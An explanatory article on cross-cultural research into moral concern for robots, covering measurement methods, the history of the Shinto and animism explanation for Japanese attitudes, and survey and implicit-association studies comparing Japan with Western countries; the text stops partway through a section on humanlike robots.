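# Cultural variation in moral concern for robots: Japan, Western countries and elsewhere

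## What moral concern for robots means and how countries are compared

Moral concern for robots is the view that how people treat a robot matters morally for the robot's own sake or, more loosely, that harming it is wrong. Researchers have compared this concern across countries, especially Japan and the United States, partly because of a popular claim that Shinto and other traditions that find spirit in things lead people in Japan to accept robots as social beings. The comparison is relevant to the legal idea of an anti-cruelty rule, which bans abusing a class of beings without granting them further rights. If lawmakers chose that class based on public concern rather than evidence that a system can suffer, the same machine could be protected in one country but not in another.

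### Four questions about a kick

In 2015 the American company Boston Dynamics published a video of an employee kicking Spot, a dog-like robot, to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers were upset. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, reprint some of the tweets and a statement from the animal-rights group PETA, which said it would not lose sleep over the incident but added that most reasonable people find "even the idea of such violence inappropriate". Others thought the reaction was ridiculous, as Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) note in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*.

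Researchers could ask somebody who has just watched that video at least four questions: whether the kick was wrong, whether the robot suffered, whether they like robots, and whether they would own one. The question about wrongness is closest to moral concern. The question about suffering is about what kind of mind, if any, the respondent believes the robot has. Liking is a feeling toward the machine, and owning one is a form of acceptance, meaning willingness to use robots, live with them or work beside them. Researchers have found that the answers to these questions can differ in every direction they have examined, even though a person who is fond of her robot vacuum cleaner probably also minds when a visitor kicks it.

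In its statement, PETA separates wrongness from suffering, and people can also sympathize with a robot without believing that it suffers. In an experiment by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), described in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, one participant wrote that the robot on the screen had no feelings but that its abuse had still made them a bit sad. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people videos of identical abuse directed at a human and at a robot and found no significant difference in how they judged its morality. It seems unlikely that these viewers thought the robot felt as much pain as the human.

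People may call mistreating a robot "wrong" for different reasons. Of the 294 works that Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, some argue from the effects of mistreatment on the machines and others from its effects on human society. Ordinary respondents also reason in both ways. Yang and colleagues showed 201 adults one of three videos of people abusing a robot. Viewers of a six-legged, spider-like machine tended to talk about technical performance and damaged property, whereas viewers of a humanoid condemned the abuser's character. Someone who thinks that abusing a robot makes the abuser more callous, or that the robot is someone else's property, will rate the abuse as wrong without any concern for the robot. A single rating of wrongness therefore measures more than moral concern in the strict sense. The scale in *Measurement of Moral Concern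 for Robots* comes closer to measuring that concern, because its items cover whether a robot has moral standing, deserves moral care and merits protection.

People can find a robot eerie and still sympathize with it, so liking is also a poor guide to moral concern. Yang and colleagues used videos of three robots being abused: a spider, a humanoid, and a two-legged robot with a rudimentary human shape. The two-legged robot scored highest for eeriness, yet software that read viewers' faces through their webcams registered more anger at its abuse than at the abuse of either other robot. Viewers themselves reported about equal anger on behalf of the two-legged robot and the humanoid, and clearly less for the spider. Each robot appeared in only one video and the abuse differed (the spider's legs were snapped off, while the two-legged robot was kicked and pushed), so the study cannot establish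 that eeriness caused the anger.

In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the same questionnaire to two samples of American adults (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). In one sample, 43% owned an AI or robotic device, compared with 29% in the other, yet the sample with more owners expressed less moral concern for AI. Individuals who read and watched more about AI, however, tended to express more concern. Familiarity can therefore go with more concern among individuals but less when whole groups are compared, so having many robots in a country does not necessarily mean that its people care about them. Questions about the use of robots are an even less direct measure of moral concern. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), which compares Germany and Japan, includes the item "Would you accept autonomous cleaning robots in your city?", and a resident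 could answer "completely" simply because the streets are dirty.

Even a sincere answer about whether mistreating a robot is wrong may not predict how someone will treat one. In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) told some participants that a robot could think and feel and others that it only appeared to. The description changed how acceptable people found abuse of the robot. But when participants met a physical robot and could humiliate it, those told that it had a mind were no less likely to do so.

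### Patients, agents and spirits

In philosophy, a moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a moral agent is a being that can do wrong and deserve blame. The employee who kicks Spot is a moral agent, but people disagree about whether Spot is a moral patient. A being can have one role without the other. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, and Harris and Anthis note that people may credit a machine with a good deal of agency but very little patiency.

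Four more terms recur in explanations of why countries might differ, and Ikari and colleagues used questionnaire items that illustrate three of them. Animism is the attribution of life, soul or spirit to things that others regard as inanimate. To measure it, they asked, for example, whether hand-made objects acquire part of their maker's soul. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. Here they typically asked questions such as to what extent the ocean has consciousness. The two ideas are distinct, since a spirit in a rock need not resemble a person, but in both countries answers on the two scales were related closely enough for the researchers to merge them. Anthropocentrism is the view that humans rank above all other beings and that other beings matter chiefly as they serve humans. People who hold this view would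 agree that humans are without doubt the most advanced form of life on earth.

Shinto is Japanese ritual and belief centred on *kami*, the spirits or gods of places, ancestors and things. Scholars often describe it as animistic and as treating people as part of nature rather than its rulers. In Japan, though, taking part in religious ritual is a weak guide to what a person believes. Ikari and colleagues found that visits to shrines, temples and other religious places correlated only weakly with supernatural belief among their Japanese respondents (0.15, against 0.43 among the Americans).

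### From two questionnaires to one number

To compare two countries, researchers recruit a sample in each, usually through a company that keeps a panel of paid volunteers, ask both samples the same questions in their own languages, and compare the average answers. The comparison depends heavily on the translation. *The Awareness Attribution Scale* (Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguards for a 14-item English questionnaire about how much awareness people attribute to a rock, a dog, a humanoid robot and a human. The researchers used machine translation to produce a first Italian draft, which two native speakers corrected, only one of whom knew the scale's purpose. A bilingual translator who had never seen the original then translated the Italian back into English.

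Back-translation revealed an ambiguity in the Italian version of the scale. The English item "can understand why it has its own identity" had been translated as "può comprendere perché ha una propria identità", which came back as "can understand because it has its own identity". The Italian *perché* means both "why" and "because", so one reader would have rated a robot's insight into itself, while another would have rated a statement close to nonsense. The researchers replaced the word with *per quale motivo*, "for what reason". The 200 Italians who then completed the scale ranked the four entities in the same order as the original English-language sample, with the robot between the rock and the dog.

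Once the answers are in, the standard way to express a gap between two groups is an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average, so *d* expresses the gap between groups relative to the ordinary differences between people. It also makes it possible to compare studies that used different scales, such as 5-point and 7-point scales. Ikari and colleagues asked 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States how acceptable it was to harm robots in various ways. They found more concern in Japan, with a *d* of 0.54, which by convention is a medium-sized effect. If the answers in both countries follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent will show more concern than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time. In the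 other 35% of pairs, the American will show more concern, and general statements about how "the Japanese feel" leave out these cases.

### Ways a comparison misleads

A gap of half a standard deviation between countries can come from the choice of sample rather than from culture. Many older studies of robots questioned students, and Ikari and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison of Japan and the United States sampled only people in college. Online panels reach a wider range of people but have their own biases. Pauketat and colleagues used two American samples, one nationally representative and the other recruited through Prolific with its "representative sample" option. The samples' average scores on a 5-point scale of moral concern for AI were 2.94 and 2.51, respectively. The published test statistic implies a *d* of about 0.45, nearly the size of the gap between Japan and the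 United States, even though both samples came from one country and answered the same questions in the same language. Age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI accounted for only about 4% of the difference between the two samples. Any international comparison that recruits its samples through different channels could have an error of this size.

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Earlier research cited in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that East Asian respondents choose midpoints more often and endpoints less often than North Americans. On a scale from 1 ("completely acceptable") to 7 ("completely unacceptable"), a group that avoids the endpoints will look more concerned than it is if its real average is below 4, and less concerned if it is above 4.

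A study by Schmidmaier and colleagues may be an example of this. They had 200 people in mainland China and 200 English-language respondents, mostly in Europe, rate the empathy of a system they had seen in a video. The two groups gave similar ratings to systems designed to seem empathic, but the Chinese respondents rated two plain apps with no show of empathy far higher, by as much as 52 points on a slider from 0 to 100. This could reflect a reluctance to give very low scores, a real cultural difference in how people read the absence of empathy, or the fact that the samples came from different panels. The study could not separate these explanations, although 52 points seems like a large difference for answering habits alone to produce.

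Behind these troubles lies a more general requirement, measurement invariance: the items must work the same way in each language or country, or the scores are not comparable. The usual model treats each answer as

answer = *τ* + *λ* × concern + error

where "concern" is the underlying attitude that nobody observes directly, *λ* is how strongly the item responds to it, and *τ* is the item's baseline, the answer expected from a person whose concern is zero. Researchers then test three conditions, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance requires the same items to cluster together in both groups. Metric invariance requires each item to have the same *λ* in both, so that a given rise in concern moves the answer equally far. Scalar invariance requires the same *τ* as well, and only then can one compare averages. If a translated item sounds a little harsher and raises *τ* by half a point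 throughout, the second country will score half a point higher with no more concern than the first.

Some scales for robots fail this test. The questionnaire in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), which 901 people answered in one of three languages, reached configural and metric invariance but not scalar invariance. Researchers can use it to study what correlates with scores within each language, but should not rank the languages by their averages. The Chinese empathy scale passed at all three levels, but its developers still could not rule out response style. They were right to be cautious, because a response habit that shifts every item by the same amount has the same effect in the model as a difference in attitude. Researchers sometimes claim more than they have tested. Sarda Gou and colleagues present their Italian results as evidence of invariance, but they report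 only that the items agree with one another and that the entities come out in the expected order. Both could be true even if the scale's baselines differed between groups.

If a gap between countries still remains after all this, it is not necessarily cultural. Louie, Björling and colleagues (2022), in *Designing for culturally responsive social robots*, describe culture as the meanings and practices that groups develop and share over time. They stress that culture changes and that one person may belong to several cultural communities. When they interviewed parents in a single school district in the American Pacific Northwest, many Chinese parents wanted a classroom robot to be an educational tool and not a toy, while some Spanish-speaking parents hoped it would also support their children emotionally. An international survey would count both groups as "United States". Countries also differ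 in the age of their populations, their industries and what their governments say about robots, and a national average cannot show which of these factors explains the gap.

Answers could depend a great deal on what respondents picture when they read the word "robot". Harris and Anthis found that definitions are varied and often vague, and that to many people the term implies something humanoid. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, replacing the spider with the two-legged robot raised reported anger by about 0.6 standard deviations, slightly more than the gap between Japan and the United States, though part of the increase may be due to the different abuse in each video. However, *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, an analysis of 1,395 stories that 465 people told about good and bad treatment of robots, found largely the same moral themes whether the robot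 resembled a human, an animal or a machine. As a precaution, Ikari and colleagues showed everyone pictures of the same three humanoids before asking about harm. They also asked whether people thought of a humanoid or a mechanical arm as a typical robot, and 82.9% of the Japanese respondents chose the humanoid, against 75.7% of the Americans.

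## How Shinto and animism became the explanation for Japan's robots

*The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), an early and much-cited text linking religion and robots in Japan, is about Buddhism, not Shinto. It is by the engineer Masahiro Mori, who also proposed the "uncanny valley", the idea that machines become eerie when they look almost human. Mori describes buddha-nature as the principle that moves everything. He takes the Buddha's teaching that "all things" have it to include rocks, bacteria and the robots that he and his colleagues built. He also argues that if human beings are appearances that arise from emptiness, whatever they make must arise from emptiness too. He concludes that people perfect their own buddha-nature by respecting it in other people and things, and he reads car accidents and pollution as warnings to those who forget this.

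Mori therefore wanted people to respect robots whether or not robots feel anything. But he wanted the same respect for insects and the wind, so his argument gives no reason to treat a robot better than a toaster. It is also weak evidence of what Japanese people absorb in childhood, since the young man was baffled and Mori had to look for an answer in the writings of Dōgen, a thirteenth-century Zen master. Schodt (2020) reports in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* that Mori came to Buddhism through his research on robots, the reverse of the order the popular claim requires.

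Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the boy robot Astro Boy in 1951, said that the Japanese "don't make a distinction between man, the superior creature, and the world about him", and that they therefore accept robots as easily as insects and rocks. Joi Ito's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* (2018) quotes the remark without a date or source and presents it as a comment on Buddhism. The lines Ito quotes contain no evidence for the claim, and Tezuka's own work suggests a different explanation. When Western observers wondered why Japan was investing so heavily in humanoids, Japanese researchers told MIT Technology Review that the Astro Boy cartoon had inspired them.

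### Blessings on the factory floor

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, foreign visitors toured Japan's automated factories and tried to work out why the country had taken to industrial robots so early. Some of the first answers were economic. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have little reason to resent robots, whatever their religion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ask a robot to show you around Japan's Expo '85* (1982) pointed to low unemployment and to timing. Robots had arrived when companies had frozen hiring after the 1973 oil crisis, so they relieved overworked staff.

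Other journalists preferred a spiritual explanation. Workers at Nissan's Zama plant and at the early plants of the robot maker Fanuc had named their robots after singers, actors and cartoon characters. The reporter Henry Scott-Stokes quoted the Tokyo psychologist Seiichiro Akiyama as saying that people in Japan responded to robots "not as machines, but as close-to-human beings". Western media widely repeated the quotation.

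This history comes from Frederik Schodt, an American writer and translator who interviewed robot makers and toured factories in both countries for *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988). Later writers have cited the book to support the animist explanation, but Schodt was more doubtful than those citations suggest. The blog New Savanna (2022) reprints a passage in which he says that animism seems closer to the surface in Japan than elsewhere, but adds that nearly every society has some (Americans name hurricanes). He also retells a story from Joseph Engelberger, the American pioneer of industrial robots, who watched two Shinto priests consecrate a pair of robots at a rural factory with thirty-two employees. The priests chanted before an altar of fruit, vegetables and fish, garlands surrounded the machines, and the general manager asked the staff to welcome their "new fellow workers".

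Schodt then describes how quickly all this faded. Officials at Kawasaki, which had made the two robots, told him that such ceremonies had become rare. A young manager explained that the robots at Fanuc's newer plants had no names because there were now too many of them. Gensuke Okada, who had helped bring Kawasaki into the business, denied that sentiment, religion or tradition had motivated the industry. Schodt called the stronger versions of the animist story "rather outrageous claims" and thought that the novelty of the machines explained part of the behaviour. If a deep habit of mind had led workers to name their robots, it is odd that they stopped once there were many of them.

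The ceremony is also weak evidence of moral concern for the robots, because nobody in the story suggests that they could be wronged. The priests blessed Engelberger and the general manager along with the robots, and Shinto priests regularly consecrate buildings and other machinery.

### Three scholarly versions

The claim moved into academic writing, and in 2006 three scholars published influential but quite different versions of it. In *‘Rinri’*, Kitano based her argument on custom. She wrote that Japanese people have long believed in spirits in the sun, mountains and trees, and later came to believe in spirits in everyday tools as well. In pre-modern Japan, people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, and on that date the tool acquired a spirit. Some people still take worn-out tools to a temple or shrine for ritual burning, or take their car to a shrine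 at New Year to pray for a year without accidents. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for robot safety and the industry's success.

These examples show that people in Japan bring machines into religious life. But drivers who take a car to a shrine want to avoid a crash, and Tmsuk wanted its industry to prosper, so both prayers are at least mainly for the benefit of people. The ritual burning of old tools comes closer to concern for the object, though it happens only after the tools are no longer useful. Kitano's account of how spirits came to inhabit tools relies on a 1985 book by Mitsukuni Yoshida, published by the carmaker Mazda, which had an interest in promoting the idea that Japanese people have a special bond with machines. Kitano also concedes that the custom of naming and dating tools is less common now, especially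 with industrial robots.

Kitano's most distinctive idea is about ethics, and it starts from the Japanese word for ethics, *rinri*. The first character, *rin*, refers to a body of people that keeps order, and the second, *ri*, to a reasonable way or course, so the word means something like the reasonable way to maintain harmonious relationships. She combines this with the philosopher Tetsuro Watsuji's observation that *ningen*, "human being", contains the characters for "person" and "between". On this view, people have moral standing through their positions in relationships, and they behave well by doing what those positions require.

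Kitano then applies this to robots. A robot enters the moral order through its owner, with whom its spirit is identified, and it keeps that identity only while the owner uses it. If the owner treats the robot properly, the robot should in turn behave respectfully and harmoniously. She warns readers not to confuse this spirit with the inner life of robots in Western science fiction. A robot that has served a family for years could therefore have some moral standing even if the whole family is certain it feels nothing.

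This is an unusual basis for moral concern. It implies, though Kitano does not say so, that an abandoned robot, or one still in its box, would have little or no moral standing. It also implies that harming a robot would be wrong because it violates a person's relationship with a thing, which is hard to separate from wronging the owner. Researchers could test her account by asking people in Japan and elsewhere about the same act of abuse, varying only whether the robot had a long-time owner. If she is right, ownership should matter more in Japan. Her own evidence is etymology, custom and experience, and she cautions that neither Japan nor "the West" is a uniform culture.

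In *Spiritual Robots* (2006), which Gygi quotes in *Robot Companions*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci wrote that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because Shinto presents the world as full of kami, and that the "sanctity" of robots makes them natural partners for people. A few pages later he observed, much as Schodt had, that animism disappeared from the workplace once the robots were no longer new. These two statements are difficult to reconcile. If robots are sacred because everything is, they should not lose their sanctity as people get used to them.

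In *Millennial Monsters*, the anthropologist Anne Allison (2006) examined the Japanese toys, games, comics, animation and cute characters that had become popular abroad. She used the term "techno-animism" for the way these goods invest technology with spirit and invite intimate attachment. As Gygi quotes her, this sensibility comes only partly from folklore and religion, and much of the rest comes from capitalism, as companies sell enchantment. Foster's review of the book likewise emphasizes how many platforms the industry found for merchandising play. Allison's argument is subtler than one that credits Shinto alone, but it does not easily explain national differences. The same characters set off crazes among children from Hong Kong to Canada, so people evidently do not need a Shinto upbringing to become attached to them.

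Popular versions dropped most of these qualifications. The Dish's *Robots And Religion, East And West* (2010) repeated a remark by the roboticist Heather Knight that animism leads the Japanese to make no distinction "between inanimate objects and humans", a claim close to Tezuka's. Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote that he had heard the explanation at a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s, from a professor whose name he could not remember. The professor illustrated it with a factory robot that had a cap and a name, although Schodt was reporting at about that time that such customs were declining. Ito also described Shinto as Japan's official religion, although Japan has had none since the Second World War.

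Still, Ito's essay is more directly about moral concern than most of the earlier writing. Ito, who identifies as a follower of Shinto, asked what rights robots might deserve and argued that people should respect all things. He also argued, without appealing to spirits, that abusing robots prepares children to accept a society in which some classes of beings dominate others. However, he mentioned an American military officer who called off a test of a many-legged mine-clearing robot because he found the test inhumane, which undercuts the essay's title.

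### The argument in steps

Few of these authors set out the whole argument, and each supplies some parts more fully than others. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In Shinto and related traditions, people attribute spirits to things, including things that humans make.
2. People who grow up around these traditions acquire the habit of treating things this way, even if they do not hold the beliefs.
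3. They extend the habit to robots.
4. They therefore include robots in moral life, and harming a robot seems wrong to them.

The explanation includes the second step because many Japanese people take part in rituals without professing much belief. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that over 80% of the population joins in some Shinto practices. It also offers an analogy for how a tradition could outlast belief in it. In parts of China where people historically farmed rice, which requires cooperation, people still think differently from those in wheat-farming areas. This shows that old ways of life can leave traces in psychology, but not that animism has done so. Visiting a shrine at New Year may not teach a child anything about machines.

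For the third step to hold, a habit that formed around mountains and hand tools must carry over to mass-produced electronics. Kitano thinks it does, because people preserve the belief in how they handle objects, whatever the objects are made of. Jennifer Robertson, another anthropologist whom Gygi quotes, goes further and writes that robots are living things within "the Shinto universe". She is describing a religious worldview, so her account doesn't show how many people in Japan share it. If people there did believe that robots are alive, the second and third steps would be unnecessary.

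The fourth step seems the weakest. An object's spirit might call for a prayer, proper disposal or careful handling without making it wrong to work the object hard or replace it. Most of the writing on Japan is about acceptance, and Tezuka's own phrase was "quiet acceptance". But someone can accept a robot as part of the natural world, as she accepts a rock, without thinking it wrong to kick it.

### The claim about Western countries

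The explanation for Japan almost always comes with a matching one for the West, which begins with the book of Genesis. As Ikari and colleagues summarize it, God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over other creatures. They note that the Qur'an similarly describes humans as God's vice-regents. Medieval Christians ranked all of creation in a "great chain of being" that rose from rocks through plants, animals, humans and angels to God. Yam and colleagues argue that as religion declined, this belief in human uniqueness survived as anthropocentrism. There is some evidence that anthropocentrism is linked to religion. In research by Chandler (1981) that Ikari and colleagues cite, American Catholics scored higher on a scale of anthropocentrism than nonreligious people did.

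Yam and colleagues suggest two ways in which this could turn people against machines. People tend to favour their own group, and a sharp line between humans and everything else places machines outside it. Capable machines also threaten humans' position at the top, both materially, by taking jobs, and symbolically, by making humans less special. Ikari and colleagues add that people who judge the worth of other beings by their likeness to humans may not extend moral concern to robots.

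The other part of the Western explanation is stories in which created beings turn on their makers, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", to *The Terminator*. Ito connects these stories to slavery, speculating that societies that enslaved people on an industrial scale learned to fear revolt and now project this fear onto machines.

But fear of robots is a poor guide to moral concern for them, and people who fear robots could even feel more concern. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* the creature becomes violent after its maker abandons it, and Čapek's robots rebel against people who exploit them. Audiences who learn from such stories that robots are dangerous may also learn that robots can be wronged. Ito's own account depends on this link between fear and mistreatment, since a slaveholder fears revolt by people he has mistreated. Western religion has also inspired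 hope about machines. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the hope that people will one day upload their minds into machines to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world.

### Three accounts and three predictions

In 2023, Yam and colleagues proposed three frameworks to explain why people in Asia might accept machines more readily than people in the West. In the historical framework, Eastern and Western traditions both began with widespread animism but diverged over the past 3,000 years. The religious framework contrasts Shinto and Buddhist ideas about the spirits of things with Jewish and Christian ideas about human uniqueness. In the exposure framework, people in Japan grow up with friendly fictional robots such as Doraemon, a robotic cat who helps a schoolboy. Their government also promotes robotics, and they may meet more real robots.

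The frameworks are only partly rivals. Yam and colleagues discuss the first two together and suspect that animism helped produce the friendly robot stories, which would make exposure one of the ways religion has its effect. Exposure leads to a different prediction about other countries, though. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have the most industrial robots relative to their workforces, but Shinto is not a traditional religion in South Korea or Singapore. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose remain untested. They also set out to explain acceptance of machines, so researchers still need to show that any of the three frameworks applies to moral concern.

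The religious account, at least, makes three predictions about moral concern that data could refute. First, people in Japan should score higher on animism than people in Western countries. Whether they do depends on the questionnaire. Ikari and colleagues used a Japanese scale of animism but dropped its questions about divinity in nature because these were so closely tied to Shinto. Keeping them could have raised Japanese scores simply because the questions described Japanese religion, but dropping them may have left out the part of animism that the explanation is about.

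Second, within a country, more animistic people should show more concern for robots. Ikari and colleagues publicly registered this hypothesis before analysing their data, and also predicted that more anthropocentric people would show less concern. If animism and concern were unrelated among individuals in Japan, it would be hard to argue that animism explains the concern of the Japanese as a group.

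The third prediction is the most demanding, and people who repeat the claim rarely consider it: the difference in animism should account for the national gap in concern. In the simplest model,

gap in concern = (difference in animism × effect of animism on concern) + remainder

where the remainder is the gap that would persist between Japanese and American respondents who were equally animistic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Japanese scored half a standard deviation higher on animism, and that each standard deviation of animism raised concern by 0.3 standard deviations. Animism would then explain 0.15 of the gap of 0.54 that Ikari and colleagues found, leaving 0.39 for everything else. To explain all of it at that rate, the average Japanese respondent would have to be 1.8 standard deviations more animistic than the average American, which would put her above about 96% of Americans.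 So the first two predictions could both be correct while animism explained only a small part of the difference between the countries.

A defender of the claim could reply that questionnaires miss this kind of belief. Kitano describes the Japanese belief in spirits as "unvocal", meaning that people practise it without stating it, so they might deny on a form that their robot has a soul and still handle it as if it did. If so, people in Japan should treat robots better than people elsewhere do.

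## Surveys of attitudes toward robots since 2005

The claim that Japan loves robots long rested mostly on anecdotes. From about 2005, researchers began asking people in several countries the same questions about robots. These questions covered liking, anxiety, comfort and acceptance rather than moral concern. Japanese respondents don't usually give more positive answers than people elsewhere, which is evidence against the popular claim.

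### Worries about robots

Many of these surveys use the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with 14 statements. The statements are about interacting with robots ("I would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people"), robots' influence on society (such as a bad influence on children), and robots that have emotions. A higher score means a more negative attitude.

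Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave the scale to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them university students. The Japanese worried more than the others about robots' influence on society, although the researchers had expected them to be especially positive. The published test statistic implies a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between the Japanese and the Dutch. The groups did not differ significantly on the rest of the scale. The researchers suggested that people in Japan see more of robots and so know more about their shortcomings.

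In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries, about half recruited at universities and the rest in online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Americans had the least negative attitudes toward interacting with robots and toward robots' social influence. Mexicans had the most negative, but only 21 took part. The researchers concluded that the Japanese were concerned about robots' impact on society and particularly about emotional interaction with them.

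Their own averages only partly support this. On social influence, the Japanese scored 2.63, the third least negative of the seven countries and significantly less negative than the Germans (2.94). They scored highest only on the questions about emotions, where they differed significantly only from the Germans. The ranking on those questions was also strange, with the Mexicans going from most negative to least. One possible reason is a scoring error. Some versions of this subscale contain statements like "I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions". Agreeing with such a statement is a positive answer, so researchers have to reverse the scores before averaging them. If that step went wrong, the apparent Japanese worry about emotional robots would really be the opposite.

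The rankings may also reflect how many of each country's respondents belonged to communities for Aibo, the robot dog. Members of these communities were much more positive about robots than other participants, and they made up 63% of the Americans and 60% of the Japanese but only 38% of the Germans and 24% of the Mexicans.

### Professors in Indiana and Osaka

MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, avoided this problem by emailing a random sample of the faculty at Indiana University and Osaka University. They received answers from 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan. About 95% of the Japanese respondents were men, compared with 52% of the Americans, so the most useful comparisons are between the men.

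The Japanese men had much more experience with robots, such as reading about them, attending exhibitions or building them. They also felt slightly warmer toward robots, rating their feelings at 0.94 on a scale from −5 (very cold) to +5 (very warm), compared with 0.42 for the American men. Both groups felt warmer toward people than toward robots, and both said they preferred people. Both also said people were more threatening than robots, the Americans more strongly.

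MacDorman and colleagues had also interviewed robotics researchers in Japan, who often mentioned Shinto animism as a reason Japan accepts robots, though none admitted to believing in it. The explanation may therefore be common in Japan partly because people there have heard it too, and a respondent who is unsure how she feels about robots might repeat it. For this reason, MacDorman and colleagues worried that questionnaires would exaggerate Japanese enthusiasm.

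A later study suggests that the difference in warmth is also not very stable. In *Walking in the uncanny valley*, Destephe, Brandao and colleagues (2015) gave 47 French and 22 Japanese people questions based on the same questionnaire, and the French participants felt warmer toward robots and safer with them. Participants also watched videos of a humanoid robot walking happily, sadly or without emotion. The researchers had predicted that Japanese viewers would find the robot less eerie because of Buddhist and Shinto traditions. They concluded that a person's general attitude toward robots influenced these reactions more than anything else they tested, including culture.

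### How an implicit association test works

To avoid the weaknesses of questionnaires, MacDorman and colleagues also used an implicit association test (IAT), which measures how closely a person associates two ideas by timing how quickly they sort pictures and words. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the test in 1998 and showed, for example, that people sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed.

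The robot version has five rounds, in which the participant sorts items with two keys:

1. Silhouettes of robots go to one key and silhouettes of humans to the other.
2. Pleasant words go to one key and unpleasant words to the other.
3. Silhouettes and words appear in mixed order, so that robots share a key with, say, pleasant words, and humans with unpleasant words.
4. The participant sorts only silhouettes again, with the keys for robots and humans swapped.
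5. Silhouettes and words appear together again, but now robots share a key with unpleasant words.

Only the two mixed rounds count toward the score. In simplified form it is

*D* = (average time when robots share a key with pleasant words − average time when they share a key with unpleasant words) ÷ standard deviation of the times in both rounds

If someone averages 800 milliseconds in the first condition and 700 in the second, with a standard deviation of 250, *D* is 0.4. Researchers usually treat a *D* of about 0.15 as a slight preference for humans, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong.

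The average score was 0.41 in favour of humans, and 0.40 for both the Japanese and the American men. The difference in warmth on the questionnaire did not appear in this test. In a second test, the researchers replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, even though both had said that people were more threatening. The association was somewhat stronger among the Americans.

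A person's reaction times might contradict her answers for several reasons. She might conceal an attitude or be unaware of it. She might also have different robots in mind, since the questionnaire asked about "robots" in general but the test showed humanoids. Several of the professors said they had at first pictured the programmable machines in their laboratories. The test may also pick up associations that she knows from films and news but does not share. In research on alcohol, for example, heavy drinkers associated alcohol with negative words on the standard test but had positive associations on a version designed to measure personal preferences.

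For these reasons, MacDorman and colleagues treat the IAT as one more source of evidence, not as a measure of what people really believe. They had expected the gap between people's survey answers and their IAT associations to be larger in Japan, where they thought the pressure to conform was stronger, but it was larger in the United States. The test also compares robots with humans, so a score in favour of humans does not mean someone dislikes robots.

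*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 158 Dutch and 162 Japanese participants, using the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS) and an Implicit Association Test (IAT). Nationality explained only about 2% of the variation in overall NARS scores in each experiment, and neither difference quite reached statistical significance. Differences on individual parts of the scale were clearer but varied between experiments. The Dutch were more negative about robots with emotions in the first experiment and about interacting with robots in the second. On the IAT, both nationalities slightly preferred humans to robots, with no significant difference between them.

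The Dutch had seemed more relaxed about robots than the Japanese in 2005, but here they seemed more negative on the same questionnaire. Attitudes may have changed, but the samples were also very different. More than half of the 389 Japanese people who signed up for the later experiments dropped out or gave incomplete data, compared with about a fifth of the Dutch. If the Japanese participants who stayed were also the ones most interested in robots, the result would make Japanese attitudes look more positive than they were.

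Dutch participants who answered more negatively on the NARS also showed a stronger preference for humans on the IAT, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. The two measures were unrelated among Japanese participants. This could mean that Japanese participants were less candid on the questionnaire, or that the NARS or the IAT works differently in Japan.

The IAT results also bear on the idea that people in Japan have an unspoken habit of respecting things. If that habit included warm feelings toward robots, it should show up in a test that does not ask people to describe their feelings. Neither study found that Japanese participants associated robots with good things significantly more than the other group did. But a person could associate robots with unpleasant words and still sense that there is something alive in them. A test that paired robots with words for living and lifeless things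 would be more relevant to animism.

### Robots that look or act human

Japanese and Western people might react similarly to robots in general but differently to humanlike ones. Castelo and Sarvary (2022) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*. In each, they asked people how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with a robot, then reversed the answers to give a comfort score from 0 to 10.

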